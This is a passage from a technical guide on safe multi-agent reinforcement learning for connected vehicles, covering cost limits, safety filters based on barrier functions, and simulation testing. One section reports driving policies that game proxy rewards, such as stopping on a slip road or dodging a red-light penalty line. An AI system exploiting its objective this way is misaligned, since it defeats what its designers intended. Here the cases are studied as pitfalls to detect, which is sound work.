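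Vehicles may stop because the multiplier has overshot. In that case the cost is well below the limit and the multiplier is falling, so the vehicles should start moving again, and a smaller step size may prevent a repeat. If the cost is close to the limit even though the vehicles stand still, the limit is probably too strict for the traffic, or the cost includes crashes that others cause. If the multiplier is zero, the cost limit isn't holding the vehicles back, and the next thing to check is the reward, which may contain a large collision penalty of its own.

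When one vehicle does all the yielding, the others may have learned to rely on it. Zheng and Gu found that the leader usually received more reward than the follower, and in the roundabout it often took the shorter inner lane and forced the follower to the outside. The same pattern can arise by chance between vehicles with equal roles, if one learns to brake early and the others never need to. Swapping the vehicles' starting positions shows whether the caution comes from the position or from one vehicle's policy. Replacing the cautious vehicle with one that doesn't yield is a harder test, but a realistic one, because the unconnected vehicle at the crossing may not yield either.

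If the multiplier keeps growing, the cost is above the limit on average. The excess equals the multiplier's growth per round divided by the step size, so growth of 0.02 with a step size of 0.1 means that the average cost is 0.2 above the limit. To find out whether any policy could meet the limit, the engineer can train one to minimize the cost alone. If even that policy exceeds the limit, the limit or the definition of the cost has to change. If it meets the limit, the problem is more likely to be the learning algorithm or the conflict with the reward.

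This warning is easy to miss when crashes are rare. In the earlier example, where one episode in 500 has an unavoidable crash and the limit is one in 1,000, the multiplier grows by 0.0001 per round at the same step size. After 500 rounds it has risen by only 0.05, and the curve looks flat.

The average cost across vehicles can also meet the limit even when one vehicle exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 1 and four vehicles have costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7. The mean is exactly 1, so a shared multiplier based on it stops changing, although vehicle 4 has nearly four times the permitted cost. With separate multipliers and a step size of 0.1, vehicle 4's multiplier would rise by 0.27 in the next round, while the others would fall or stay at zero. When all vehicles share one policy, the engineer should instead compare costs by approach road and planned turn, since the same policy can be safe for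 going straight but dangerous for turning left.

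## Checking actions while the vehicles drive

A cost limit applies to an average, so a policy that meets it can still choose an action that causes a crash. Policies also perform worse on roads they weren't trained on. Xu and colleagues trained 30 policies, half on a roundabout and half on an intersection, and ran each on both maps. The ten safest had 0.05 collisions per km on the map they were trained on and 0.59 on the other. The remaining 20 averaged about 0.8 on their training map and 1.4 on the other.

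An engineer can therefore add a safety filter, which checks every action just before the vehicle carries it out. The check relies on a model of how the vehicles move and on the information they have about each other, not on how well the policy learned.

### Removing, replacing or adjusting an action

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of filter:

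- Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If another car is alongside on the left, the filter deletes "change left" and the policy picks from the other options.
- Replacement lets the policy choose freely and substitutes a verified action, such as full braking, if the choice fails the check.
- Projection moves the action to the nearest one that passes. If the policy asks for 2 m/s² of acceleration and the highest safe value is 0.5 m/s², the vehicle accelerates at 0.5 m/s².

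Let $a$ be the proposed action, $\mathcal A(s)$ the set of actions that the check can verify as safe in state $s$, and $\psi(s)$ the substitute. The vehicle then carries out

$$
\text{replacement: } \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a\in\mathcal A(s)\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
\qquad\qquad
\text{projection: } \arg\min_{\hat a\in\mathcal A(s)}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a).
$$

Projection keeps the corrections small, but it needs a measure of distance between actions, and when the actions are a short list of options, none is obviously the nearest to "change left". Replacement is simpler, and a prepared substitute is the only option when there is too little time to compute all the safe actions. Replacement also did best on average in experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, who tested five learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, though neither task involves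 other road users.

All three kinds need a model that covers everything the real vehicles and their surroundings might do. To keep the check fast, engineers usually use a simplified model that includes some movements that can't happen, so the filter rejects some safe actions.

### The quadratic program

Most projection filters for vehicles use the barrier condition, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. With $u$ for the vehicle's acceleration and steering, $u_{\text{nom}}$ for the values that the policy proposes, $h$ for the margin and $\kappa$ for the largest share of the margin that the vehicle may lose in one step, the filter solves

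$$
\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(x_k),
\qquad u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}.
$$

This is a quadratic program when it minimises a squared distance and the conditions are linear in $u$. A computer can solve it in milliseconds. Each additional requirement, such as keeping a gap to another car or staying within a lane edge, adds one condition. In *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions*, Hegde and Bouroche write the same problem in terms of the correction. A conventional controller turns the policy's lane-change decision into acceleration and steering, and the filter adds the smallest correction that satisfies every condition.

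*A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach For Safe and Efficient Behavior Planning* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes an early filter for connected vehicles that combines replacement with projection. A policy chooses whether the vehicle keeps its lane, changes left or changes right. A quadratic program then searches for safe steering and acceleration for that manoeuvre. If it finds none, the filter discards the manoeuvre and tries the one with the next-highest estimated value. If no manoeuvre works, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, which is heavily penalised in training.

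Han and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated three-lane motorway with connected and human-driven vehicles. In heavy traffic, vehicles with the filter carried out no unsafe actions, while an unfiltered method with a collision penalty averaged 242,976 per episode. This result is weaker evidence if the same check both defines unsafe actions and removes them. The distances between vehicles are better evidence. The minimum following distance was set at 18.5 m, and no gap fell below it over 500 steps. They left errors in communication and sensing to future work.

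The proof assumes that the quadratic program has a solution in every safe state. The program includes a slack variable, which loosens the condition, at a large penalty, when it cannot otherwise be met. The guarantee therefore depends on the bound on the slack. If the slack never exceeds $Z$, the margin can fall to $-Z/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a slack of 0.2 m in every step would let the margin fall to −2 m.

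### Safe for one step, trapped in the next

A car drives at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle. It can brake at up to 6 m/s², so it needs about 16 m to stop. The margin is the remaining gap, and the filter lets it shrink by at most 20% in each 0.1 s step.

| Margin | Largest permitted loss in the next step | Distance at constant speed | Distance after braking fully |
|---|---|---|---|
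| 20 m | 4.0 m | 1.4 m | 1.34 m |
| 10 m | 2.0 m | 1.4 m | 1.34 m |
| 7 m | 1.4 m | 1.4 m | 1.34 m |
| 5.6 m | 1.12 m | 1.4 m | 1.34 m |

The filter doesn't require any braking until the margin is down to 7 m, less than half the stopping distance. In the next step, the condition allows the car to cover at most 1.12 m, but full braking slows it by only 0.6 m/s, so it still covers 1.34 m and no permitted action satisfies the condition. Even if the car brakes fully from there, it hits the stopped vehicle at about 11 m/s.

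A filter is recursively feasible if applying a permitted action now guarantees that another will exist at every later step. The filter in the example isn't, because the gap alone is not a true control barrier function for a car with limited brakes. Lowering the permitted loss from 20% to 4% would fix this case, but the car would then start braking 35 m away, twice as far as necessary, and a faster car could still be left with no permitted action.

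### The Backup-Horizon filter

Xu and colleagues solve this by checking whether the vehicles could all still stop safely after the proposed action. They call the method the Backup-Horizon control barrier function, and it works in five steps.

The filter treats each vehicle as a rectangle, which leaves a car more room in a narrow lane than a circle would. It treats each lane edge as a chain of straight segments. The margin between two vehicles is the exact distance between their rectangles minus a clearance of 10 cm, and it is negative if the rectangles overlap. The clearance from lane edges is 2 cm.

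The filter predicts where every vehicle would go if it braked as hard as possible while steering along the middle of its route. The prediction runs until all the vehicles have stopped. From 50 km/h, this takes at most 26 steps, or 2.6 s.

**The smallest margin.** For each pair of vehicles and each lane edge, the filter takes the smallest margin $h$ along this prediction. With $\bar x_{k+t}$ for the predicted state $t$ steps ahead and $N$ for the number of steps until everyone has stopped, the backup value and the condition on it are

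$$
B(x_k)=\min_{1\le t\le N}h(\bar x_{k+t}),
\qquad
B(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,B(x_k).
$$

The car from the example needs 17.0 m to stop in this model, because a braking command reduces the distance it travels only from the following step. With a gap of 20 m, its backup value is 3.0 m. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the value may fall as low as 1.5 m in the next step. Keeping the same speed lowers it to 1.6 m, so the filter doesn't intervene. Keeping that speed for another step would lower it to 0.2 m, below the new minimum of 0.8 m, so the filter makes the car brake at about 2.6 m/s². The gap is still more than 18 m at that point, whereas the one-step filter wouldn't have braked until the gap was 7 m.

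If the vehicles start from a state in which they can stop safely, the filter always permits full braking and is therefore recursively feasible. Full braking follows the prediction that the filter has already checked, so the smallest margin can't get worse. It also satisfies the conditions for all pairs and lane edges at once, so these conditions can't contradict each other.

**The split.** The margin between vehicles 1 and 2 depends on both their actions, but each has to choose without knowing the other's choice. Both vehicles therefore calculate the same two braking predictions. If the predicted gap after $t$ steps is $d_t$ metres, the vehicles may together use up

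$$
m_t=d_t-0.1-(1-\kappa)B ,
$$

and vehicle 1 receives the share

$$
w_{12}=\frac{f_{12}+4.6}{f_{12}+f_{21}+9.2},
$$

where $f_{12}$ is how far vehicle 2 lies ahead of vehicle 1, or zero if it lies behind, and 4.6 m is the length of a vehicle. If vehicle 1 follows vehicle 2 with 20 m between their centres, its share is 84%. Suppose the predicted gap is smallest at 1.1 m, so $B$ is 1.0 m. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the vehicles may use up 0.5 m of it, 0.42 m for the rear vehicle and 0.08 m for the front one, and 0.6 m remains whatever each of them does.

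Both vehicles measure their movement along the same fixed line between the two predicted rectangles. An older method gives each vehicle half of the gap and checks that vehicle against the other's predicted braking. This check can fail when neither vehicle brakes as predicted, because together they can close more of the gap than the two halves allow.

To make these checks, each vehicle needs only the regular broadcasts that the others send once per step. The vehicles don't negotiate or exchange their chosen actions.

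The exact conditions aren't linear, so each vehicle solves an approximate quadratic program and then tests the result against the exact conditions. If the result fails, the filter corrects the program and tries again, up to three times. If it still finds no valid action, the vehicle brakes fully.

### Tests on a roundabout and an intersection

The tests used maps of two real sites in Aachen, Germany: a roundabout with 16 simulated vehicles and an intersection without signals with 12. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose ten fast, unsafe policies from an early stage of training. Each policy drove three one-minute runs on each map, for a total of 60 runs per filter, or 14 hours of driving when the time of all vehicles is added together.

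A run "loses the guarantee" if the braking prediction violates a margin at any step. A fallback is a step in which the filter stops adjusting an action and makes the vehicle brake fully.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step condition, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
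| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Earlier braking filter, fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Replacement by full braking | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup-Horizon, one central computer | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Backup-Horizon, each vehicle separately | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

With the one-step filters, every collision followed a step in which the quadratic program had no solution, as the braking example predicts. Exact vehicle shapes didn't prevent this. A version of the Backup-Horizon filter with rounded, slightly oversized vehicles had no collisions, but it fell back on full braking about twice as often as the version with exact shapes. The safety gain therefore comes from looking further ahead, while using exact shapes reduces how often the filter intervenes.

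None of the filters that look ahead to a stop had any collisions, but they differ in how often they cause full braking. With 14 vehicles, the average over the two maps, replacement causes about nine full-braking steps per second, while the Backup-Horizon filter causes about one every two seconds.

The simulator moved the vehicles with the same equations that the filter used for its predictions. The proof implies zero collisions under those conditions, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works and that traffic keeps flowing. They can't show what happens when a real car brakes differently from its model.

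Filtering is hard to scale when many vehicles constrain one another, which is partly why Xu and Alrifaee turned the barrier condition into a training reward. The separate filters largely remove this problem. Their average computing time rose from 3.3 ms with two vehicles to 8.0 ms with 50, well within the 100 ms step. A central computer took more than 100 ms with 20 or more vehicles.

### Replacing 1,264 human drivers

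To compare the policies with human drivers, Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of the same roundabout. They selected 112 periods with only cars and vans on the road, in which 1,264 vehicles drove 115 km in total. In the simulation, they replaced each human-driven vehicle with a controlled one that entered at the recorded time, position and speed and followed the same route. The policies had already trained on this roundabout with the filter running.

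| Measure | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Gap in time at which half enter first | 3.89 s | 1.39 s |
| Median jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

The median travel time was 14% shorter, no vehicle collided or touched a lane edge, and all reached their destinations. About 90% of the time saved came before the vehicles joined the ring. Human drivers usually waited unless the next circulating car was about four seconds away, while the filtered vehicles often entered with less than two seconds to spare.

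They could do this partly because the filter has no rule about right of way. In one case, a vehicle entered just ahead of another, which had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. This caused less total delay than if the first vehicle had waited, but on a real roundabout the second driver would have had priority and might not have expected to brake. The simulation had replaced all the human drivers, so none had to react to the policies. The ride was also rougher, with about four times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

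### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires an exact motion model, a safe start, and cooperative vehicles that communicate reliably and without delay. A safe start means that the vehicles can still avoid a collision when the filter takes over and whenever another vehicle appears later. The table shows which assumption each kind of failure violates. The examples use a car at 50 km/h.

| Failure on the road | Broken assumption | Example |
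|---|---|---|
| Wet surface or worn brakes | Exact motion model | At 4 m/s² instead of 6, the car stops in 24 m instead of 16 |
| Brakes that respond late | Exact motion model | A delay of 0.2 s adds 2.8 m |
| A car pulling out of a hidden driveway | Safe start | At 10 m, full braking can't prevent the crash |
| An unconnected car running a red light | Cooperation | The filter has no route for it and can't make it brake |
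| A pedestrian or cyclist in the road | Cooperation | The same |
| A wrong position in a message | Accurate shared states | An error of 0.5 m is five times the clearance |
| A late or lost message | Reliable, delay-free communication | After 0.1 s, the sender can be 1.4 m further on |

The motion model matters most when vehicles follow each other closely. If two identical cars drive at 50 km/h just 1 m apart, the filter predicts that both brake equally hard, so the gap stays at 1 m and the state counts as safe. If the rear car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 3.2 m more to stop than the front car, so the two collide. With the parameters used earlier, RSS requires 21 m between two cars at the slightly lower speed of 13 m/s, because it allows for a late response and weaker brakes. The filter permits the short gaps that save time at the roundabout because it leaves out these margins.

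Late messages can also disrupt how two vehicles split the available gap. Each vehicle calculates its share from what it knows about both. If their data differ in age, the shares may no longer add up to one, and together the vehicles can use more of the gap than is available.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only at the moments when the filter runs. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between checks, and the proof doesn't rule out the corners of two vehicles touching briefly in that time.

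At the example crossing, the unconnected vehicle does not meet the cooperation assumption. The filter could allow for anything that vehicle can physically do, but it would then have to keep a much larger area free. In the time a connected car takes to brake to a stop over 16 m, an unconnected one that keeps its speed covers 32 m. Hegde and Bouroche note that such worst-case assumptions make vehicles overly cautious. Their design avoids this by assuming that all vehicles are connected and that no message is late or lost. Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic, pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

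Krasowski and colleagues describe a common compromise of guaranteeing only that the vehicle itself doesn't cause a collision, much as RSS does. This makes a proof possible in mixed traffic, but crashes caused by others still happen.

### Caution and deadlock

A filter can be too cautious because of its model, its shapes or its condition. In the study by Li, Yu and colleagues, the fixed barrier left 86% of crossings unfinished. The Backup-Horizon filter reduces performance much less, although its split rejects some safe combinations, such as one vehicle using more than its share while the other uses less. Compared with central control, this reduced average speed by at most 1% with up to 20 vehicles and at most 5% with more. The choice of $\kappa$ had a larger effect. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the number of vehicles reaching their exit from 1.20 to 1.02 per second without improving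 safety, since there were no collisions at either setting.

The comparison with unfiltered driving overstates how much the filter would improve traffic flow on a road. In the simulation, a vehicle that collides restarts on a new route and never completes its original trip. Some of the rise from 0.87 to 1.20 vehicles per second therefore comes from avoiding crashes rather than from smoother driving.

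None of the proofs guarantees that the vehicles make progress, so the four-way deadlock at the crossing satisfies every condition of the filter. Oversized shapes make deadlocks more likely, since two cars with just enough room to pass each other in a narrow street may both stop. The policy has to resolve deadlocks, and Xu and colleagues include a penalty for them in its reward.

### Policies that rely on the filter

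A filter that only corrects actions leaves the policy as unsafe as before. If the filter fails, for example because messages stop arriving, nothing corrects the dangerous actions the policy outputs. Engineers can measure how much a vehicle relies on its filter by testing the same policy with and without it, as Zhang and colleagues did in simulation.

Training with the filter on can reduce the reliance, but if requests for gentle and full acceleration both end in the same braking, the policy has no reason to prefer the gentler one. Han and colleagues also object that overriding a policy with a backup controller interrupts its learning.

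Xu and colleagues address this with a penalty for each correction. With $a$ and $\omega$ for the acceleration and steering rate after filtering, and $a_{\text{nom}}$ and $\omega_{\text{nom}}$ for the values that the policy proposed, they subtract

$$
3\,\Delta t\left(\frac{|a-a_{\text{nom}}|}{v_{\max}}+\frac{|\omega-\omega_{\text{nom}}|}{\delta_{\max}}\right)
$$

from the reward, where $\Delta t$ is the step of 0.1 s, $v_{\max}$ the top speed and $\delta_{\max}$ the largest steering angle. If the policy asks for 3 m/s² of acceleration and the filter brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the penalty is 0.19. A request for 1 m/s² costs only 0.15, so the policy can now learn from the difference.

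They trained the ten unsafe policies further in this way, on both maps. Each of the 20 training runs covered just under six hours of traffic, about 21 minutes in each of 16 parallel copies of the simulator, and none had a collision. When the policies then drove for eight minutes without a filter, they had 0.04 collisions per km, down from 0.89 before the extra training. Extra training without a filter, using a reward based on time to collision, only lowered the rate to 0.59. A reward based on the Backup-Horizon condition lowered it about as much as training with the filter did, but the vehicles collided 0.96 times per km during training.

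The filter also changed fewer of the policies' actions, 6.1% compared with 13.7% before, and full-braking fallbacks fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 vehicle steps. More vehicles reached their exits than before, so the policies were not just driving more cautiously. Policies trained with full braking as the replacement action had the same collision rate of 0.04, so the interruption that Han and colleagues warn about did no visible harm here.

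Krasowski and colleagues also found that a penalty for triggering the check improved training, and Hegde and Bouroche propose a similar term for lane changes. Reliance on the filter is still large by road standards. At 0.04 collisions per km, a policy without its filter would collide about once every 25 km, so a vehicle that loses the filter should stop as soon as it safely can.

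## Testing in simulation whether a policy within its limit is safe

A trained policy's average cost shows whether it meets its limit, but only under the engineer's definition of cost. To test whether the policy is safe, the engineer also has to count collisions with a detector that doesn't depend on that definition, and report both results. If the policy meets the limit but still collides often, the cost or the limit fails to capture the danger. If it collides often and also exceeds the limit, the training has failed, and the definition of cost may be fine.

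### What to count

Suppose the four connected vehicles follow their policies for 1,000 test episodes at the example crossing, and each vehicle covers 200 m per episode. Eight episodes contain a collision. Vehicle 4 hits the unconnected vehicle in five of them, and vehicles 1 and 4 hit each other in the other three.

| | Episodes with a collision | Distance driven | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
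| Vehicle 1 | 0.3% | 200 km | 67 km |
| Vehicles 2 and 3, each | 0% | 200 km | no collisions |
| Vehicle 4 | 0.8% | 200 km | 25 km |
| All four together | 0.8% | 800 km | 100 km |

Vehicle 4 is involved in every collision, but the group's collision rate per kilometre is only a quarter of that vehicle's, so the engineer should report collisions for each vehicle as well as for the group. The group's collisions need a separate count, because adding up the vehicles' collisions gives 11 instead of 8. The engineer should break down violations of the safety margin in the same way and include their duration and the worst shortfall. The results should also include completed trips and each vehicle's longest wait, because a policy can avoid collisions by keeping the vehicles parked.

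The cause of each collision also matters. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tested policies from the streets of Tartu in CARLA, an open driving simulator, on three sets of routes. One of the two policies was in 15 collisions with other vehicles, which the paper sorts by cause. Five were side-swipes, three happened while the policy was overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two followed a failure to yield at a four-way stop. The other five are weak evidence about the policy: in three, another vehicle hit the policy's car from behind, in one, a vehicle drove at it head-on, and in one, the two cars already overlapped when the route began.

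### Conditions to vary

The engineer should freeze the policy before testing and use the same starting positions and random numbers in every condition, so that any difference in collisions comes from the condition and not from easier traffic. Changing one thing at a time shows which change caused more collisions. Testing the changes together afterwards is also useful, because a hazard that is manageable with working communication may be fatal without it.

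| Condition | Change from the basic test | What extra collisions would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | Same policy, no run-time check | The policy relies on the filter |
| Unseen roads | Junctions that were not in training | It learned particular roads |
| Hazards | A vehicle runs a red light or brakes suddenly | It expects others to follow the rules |
| Late or lost messages | Delays, and gaps of half a second or more | It relies on fresh data |
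| Human-driven vehicles | Driver models and recorded traffic | It expects others to drive as it does |

The filter and the roads need separate tests. Xu and colleagues' ten safest policies had about 12 times as many collisions per kilometre on the map they hadn't trained on. A policy can also get stuck on new roads without crashing. In CARLA, the Tartu policies sometimes halted partway through tight turns they had room to complete, and the researchers suspect that training had not included such turns. The vehicle can be unfamiliar too. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% without including the changes in the policy's input.

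Random message losses are too easy a test. If each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance that the last five are all missing at a given moment is 1 in 100,000. A lorry that blocks the signal for half a second removes all five, and a car at 50 km/h moves 7 m in that time. A policy that has learned to satisfy its constraints can also become worse at doing so under deliberate disturbance, as Zhu and colleagues found in several simulated multi-agent tasks.

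### A limit that overlapping cars can meet

Zhang and colleagues' study of connected vehicles facing a hazard is a useful early case because it tested several of these conditions and its cost limit is easy to check by hand. The cost, the limit and the test results are the same in the March 2023 revision and the version published at a robotics conference later that year.

Each connected vehicle $i$ has a cost equal to its distance from the nearest other vehicle, taking the smaller of the distances before and after its action. With $l$ for positions before the action and $l'$ for positions after it,

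$$
c_i=\min_{\kappa}\ \min\big(\lVert l_i-l_\kappa\rVert,\ \lVert l'_i-l'_\kappa\rVert\big),
\qquad
\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}0.9^k\,c_i(s^k,a^k)\Big]\ge 10 ,
$$

where $\kappa$ runs over the other connected vehicles nearby and every vehicle that the sensors detect. A high cost is good here, so the limit is a minimum.

If the distance is 1 m at every step, the sum is

$$
1+0.9+0.81+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10 ,
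$$

which meets the limit exactly. But $l$ is a vehicle's position, not the edge of its bodywork. Two cars 1.8 m wide whose centres are 1 m apart overlap, whichever way they point. A pair of policies could satisfy this constraint while driving through each other for the whole episode, if the simulator allowed it.

The limit is looser still for vehicles that start further apart. If the nearest vehicle is 10 m away before and after the first action, the first term of the sum is 10. Distances can't be negative, so later terms can't bring that episode's sum below the limit, even if there is a crash in the second step. At a constant distance of 5 m, the sum meets the limit after three steps.

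This probably affected training. The multiplier in Zhang and colleagues' method starts at zero and rises only while the accumulated distance is below 10. If the vehicles began their episodes at ordinary distances, the multiplier may have stayed at zero, and the policies would then have learned only from the reward, a weighted sum of all the connected vehicles' speeds.

A larger limit wouldn't fix the definition. Requiring a total of 50 instead of 10 corresponds to a constant distance of 5 m, but a car that starts 50 m from its nearest neighbour meets that requirement in one step. A cost that counts only how far each gap falls below a required distance, with a maximum on the total, avoids this problem because a long gap early on can't make up for a short one later.

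### The hazard tests

The tests used three scenarios in CARLA. In the first, three connected vehicles cross an intersection while another vehicle runs a red light from the side. In the second, three connected vehicles and one unconnected vehicle are driving on a motorway when another unconnected vehicle suddenly brakes hard. The third is a crowded version of the motorway scenario with ten vehicles, five of them connected, and the policies were not trained on it. The braking vehicle used at least 90% of its braking power, while the connected vehicles' ordinary braking action used at most 50%.

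Zhang and colleagues trained each version of their method for 200 episodes per scenario, very little by current standards, whereas the Tartu policies trained on at least 57 years' worth of driving. A run-time filter removed any action that failed a barrier check and triggered an emergency stop if none passed. The full method also used a neural network designed to track how vehicles move in relation to each other, which a comparison version replaced with a simpler network. The table gives the collision-free rate.

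| Test | No filter | Filter, plainer network | Filter, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 20% | 86% | 94% |
| Motorway | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Crowded motorway | 0% | 70% | 78% |
| Intersection, no communication | 20% | 44% | 44% |
| Crowded motorway, no communication | 0% | 46% | 48% |

The filter made by far the largest difference. It also raised the average reward per episode from 445 to 587 at the intersection and from 185 to 927 on the motorway, so it didn't protect the vehicles by keeping them stopped.

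Zhang and colleagues don't report the accumulated distances, so we don't know whether the policies met the limit of 10. The unfiltered policies collided in 80% to 100% of episodes, but they may well have met the limit anyway. That would be consistent with a multiplier that stayed at zero, although the short training could also explain the poor results. Either way, the experiment provides much more evidence about the filter than about the constraint.

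The comparison with the unfiltered version doesn't show what happens when a filter fails on the road, because the unfiltered version was a separate policy trained without one. It also isn't clear how the filter handled the red-light runner, which came from the side. As the paper describes it, the barrier check compares a vehicle with those ahead of and behind it in its own lane or the lane it is entering.

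Communication helped only the filtered vehicles. Without it, their collision-free rate fell from 94% to 44% at the intersection and from 78% to 48% on the crowded motorway, while the unfiltered rates stayed at 20% and 0%. At the intersection, the connected vehicles no longer received the roadside radar's warning and couldn't respond to the red-light runner until it came into view. On the motorway, a vehicle had no warning that another was about to change into the same lane.

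This test removed all communication from policies that had always trained with it. Late messages may be more dangerous than no messages in some situations, since a vehicle that detects it has no data can slow down, while one with old data may act as if the road were clear. Zhang and colleagues left noisy and erroneous shared data for later work.

The paper doesn't give the number of test episodes either. Every rate in the table is an even percentage, which suggests 50 per scenario. If so, the full method avoided a collision in 47 of 50 episodes at the intersection, and the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 98%. The full method would have beaten the plainer network by four episodes there and four on the crowded motorway, which is weak evidence. But the effects of the filter and of communication are far too large to be due to chance.

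The share of episodes without a collision drops from 90% on the motorway to 78% on the crowded motorway, partly because there are more vehicles. If three vehicles avoid collisions in 90% of episodes, five vehicles with the same individual risk would avoid them in about 84%, assuming they fail independently. Results per vehicle would separate this effect from the difficulty of the traffic. Results per kilometre would make the rates easier to judge. For example, if each car at the intersection drove 100 m, a collision in 6% of episodes would mean one collision per 5 km of combined driving.

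That estimate applies only to hazardous situations, because every episode contained a hazard. If a vehicle runs a red light in front of the group at one crossing in 1,000, and 6% of those cases end in a collision, red-light runners add only one collision in about 17,000 crossings. The collision rate in the other 999 crossings therefore matters more. Zhang and colleagues also ran the intersection and the motorway without the hazard, and the full method had no collisions. But if this test also had 50 episodes, the true rate could still be almost 6%, a thousand times the contribution from red-light runners. Showing that a policy is safe in ordinary traffic therefore takes many more episodes than showing that it handles hazards well.

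### Policies that exploit a traffic measure

Collision counts can't reveal a policy that keeps traffic flowing while disadvantaging one vehicle. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies for cars joining a motorway from a slip road among simulated human drivers. The aim was a short average journey time with gentle acceleration. In one version, they replaced journey time with the average speed of all vehicles, which sounds almost equivalent.

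Policies with small networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

In an invented example, 19 cars drive on the motorway and one waits on the slip road to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 13 m/s. If it keeps waiting, 19 travel at 15 m/s and one at zero, for an average of 14.25 m/s. A joint constraint requiring an average speed of at least 14 m/s would therefore reject the merge and accept the blocked slip road, though neither case involves a collision. Measuring the longest wait of any single vehicle would reveal the blocked car in one episode.

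Pan and colleagues tried four flawed objectives for traffic, and three of them led to worse results on the real aim. In all three, the behaviour changed suddenly at some network size rather than worsening gradually. A larger network trained on the same objective may therefore fail a test that a small one passes, so engineers have to repeat the tests whenever they change the network's size.

Three automatic detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy to identify the bad ones. On the average-speed version, they gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one in 53%, 55% and 71% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring journey time directly is much more reliable when the simulator can provide it.

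Researchers still use the merging task. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reproduced the stopped car on the slip road, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes the task among its test environments. Driving researchers give the problem less attention. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), studies seldom analyse how reward design affects overall traffic efficiency.

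A newer example comes from the Tartu policies. Their simulator represented a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and training penalised a vehicle for crossing the line on red. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so some vehicles learned to swing into that lane, drive around the end of the line and continue through the red light without a penalty.

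The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. In the other 84% or so, the vehicle had already crossed the line when the light changed. Training allowed this, but CARLA counts a violation if the vehicle isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Most of the violations therefore reflect a mismatch between the two definitions rather than a fault in the policy, but the total also includes cars driving on the wrong side of the road.

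They did the same for 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, no other vehicle was present or the policy didn't have to yield to one. In another 24%, the policy yielded but stopped before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. Training didn't penalize passing a stop sign, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs.

An engineer can't always predict such behaviour from the objective. GigaFlow, the system the Tartu project set out to reproduce, had hardly any red-light violations in CARLA, even though, as far as the Tartu researchers know, its penalty was very similar to theirs.

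### Merging into recorded traffic

An aggressive policy looks safe in simulation if the other drivers always brake for a merging car. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) tested a merging policy among several kinds of simulated driver and in recorded motorway traffic.

They trained nine vehicles together, one on the slip road and eight on the motorway, all using the same network. Each vehicle has its own reward for keeping close to 15 m/s and accelerating gently, and each pair shares a penalty for getting too close. Because both vehicles in a pair lose the same amount, a single function $\Phi$ can represent everybody's interests. If only vehicle $i$ changes its policy, its total reward $J_i$ and the shared function change by the same amount:

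$$
\Delta J_i=\Delta\Phi .
$$

If vehicle 1 avoids a near miss that would have taken five points each from it and vehicle 2, its own reward and $\Phi$ both rise by five. Training therefore maximises $\Phi$ to try to find a point where no vehicle can gain by changing only its own policy. The proof assumes that such a change does not affect how the other vehicles move, but their policies observe the vehicle and can react to it, so the tests are stronger evidence than the theory.

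The method has no cost limit. Safety comes from the shared penalties and from a rule that vehicles on the motorway may only choose actions that keep the time to collision above 3 s. For comparison, Yan and Liu used the same reward to train a second policy for the merging car alone, among simulated drivers who followed a standard rule-based model. The collision counts are averages over five training runs, so some aren't whole numbers.

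| Surrounding traffic | Merging car | Collisions | Average closest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same learned policy | trained together | 0 of 500 | 40.7 m | 11.0 m/s |
| Rule-based drivers | trained together | 0 of 500 | 13.6 m | 5.7 m/s |
| Constant speed | trained together | 15.4 of 500 | 25.8 m | 1.8 m/s |
| Constant speed | trained alone | 15.6 of 500 | 11.5 m | 2.1 m/s |
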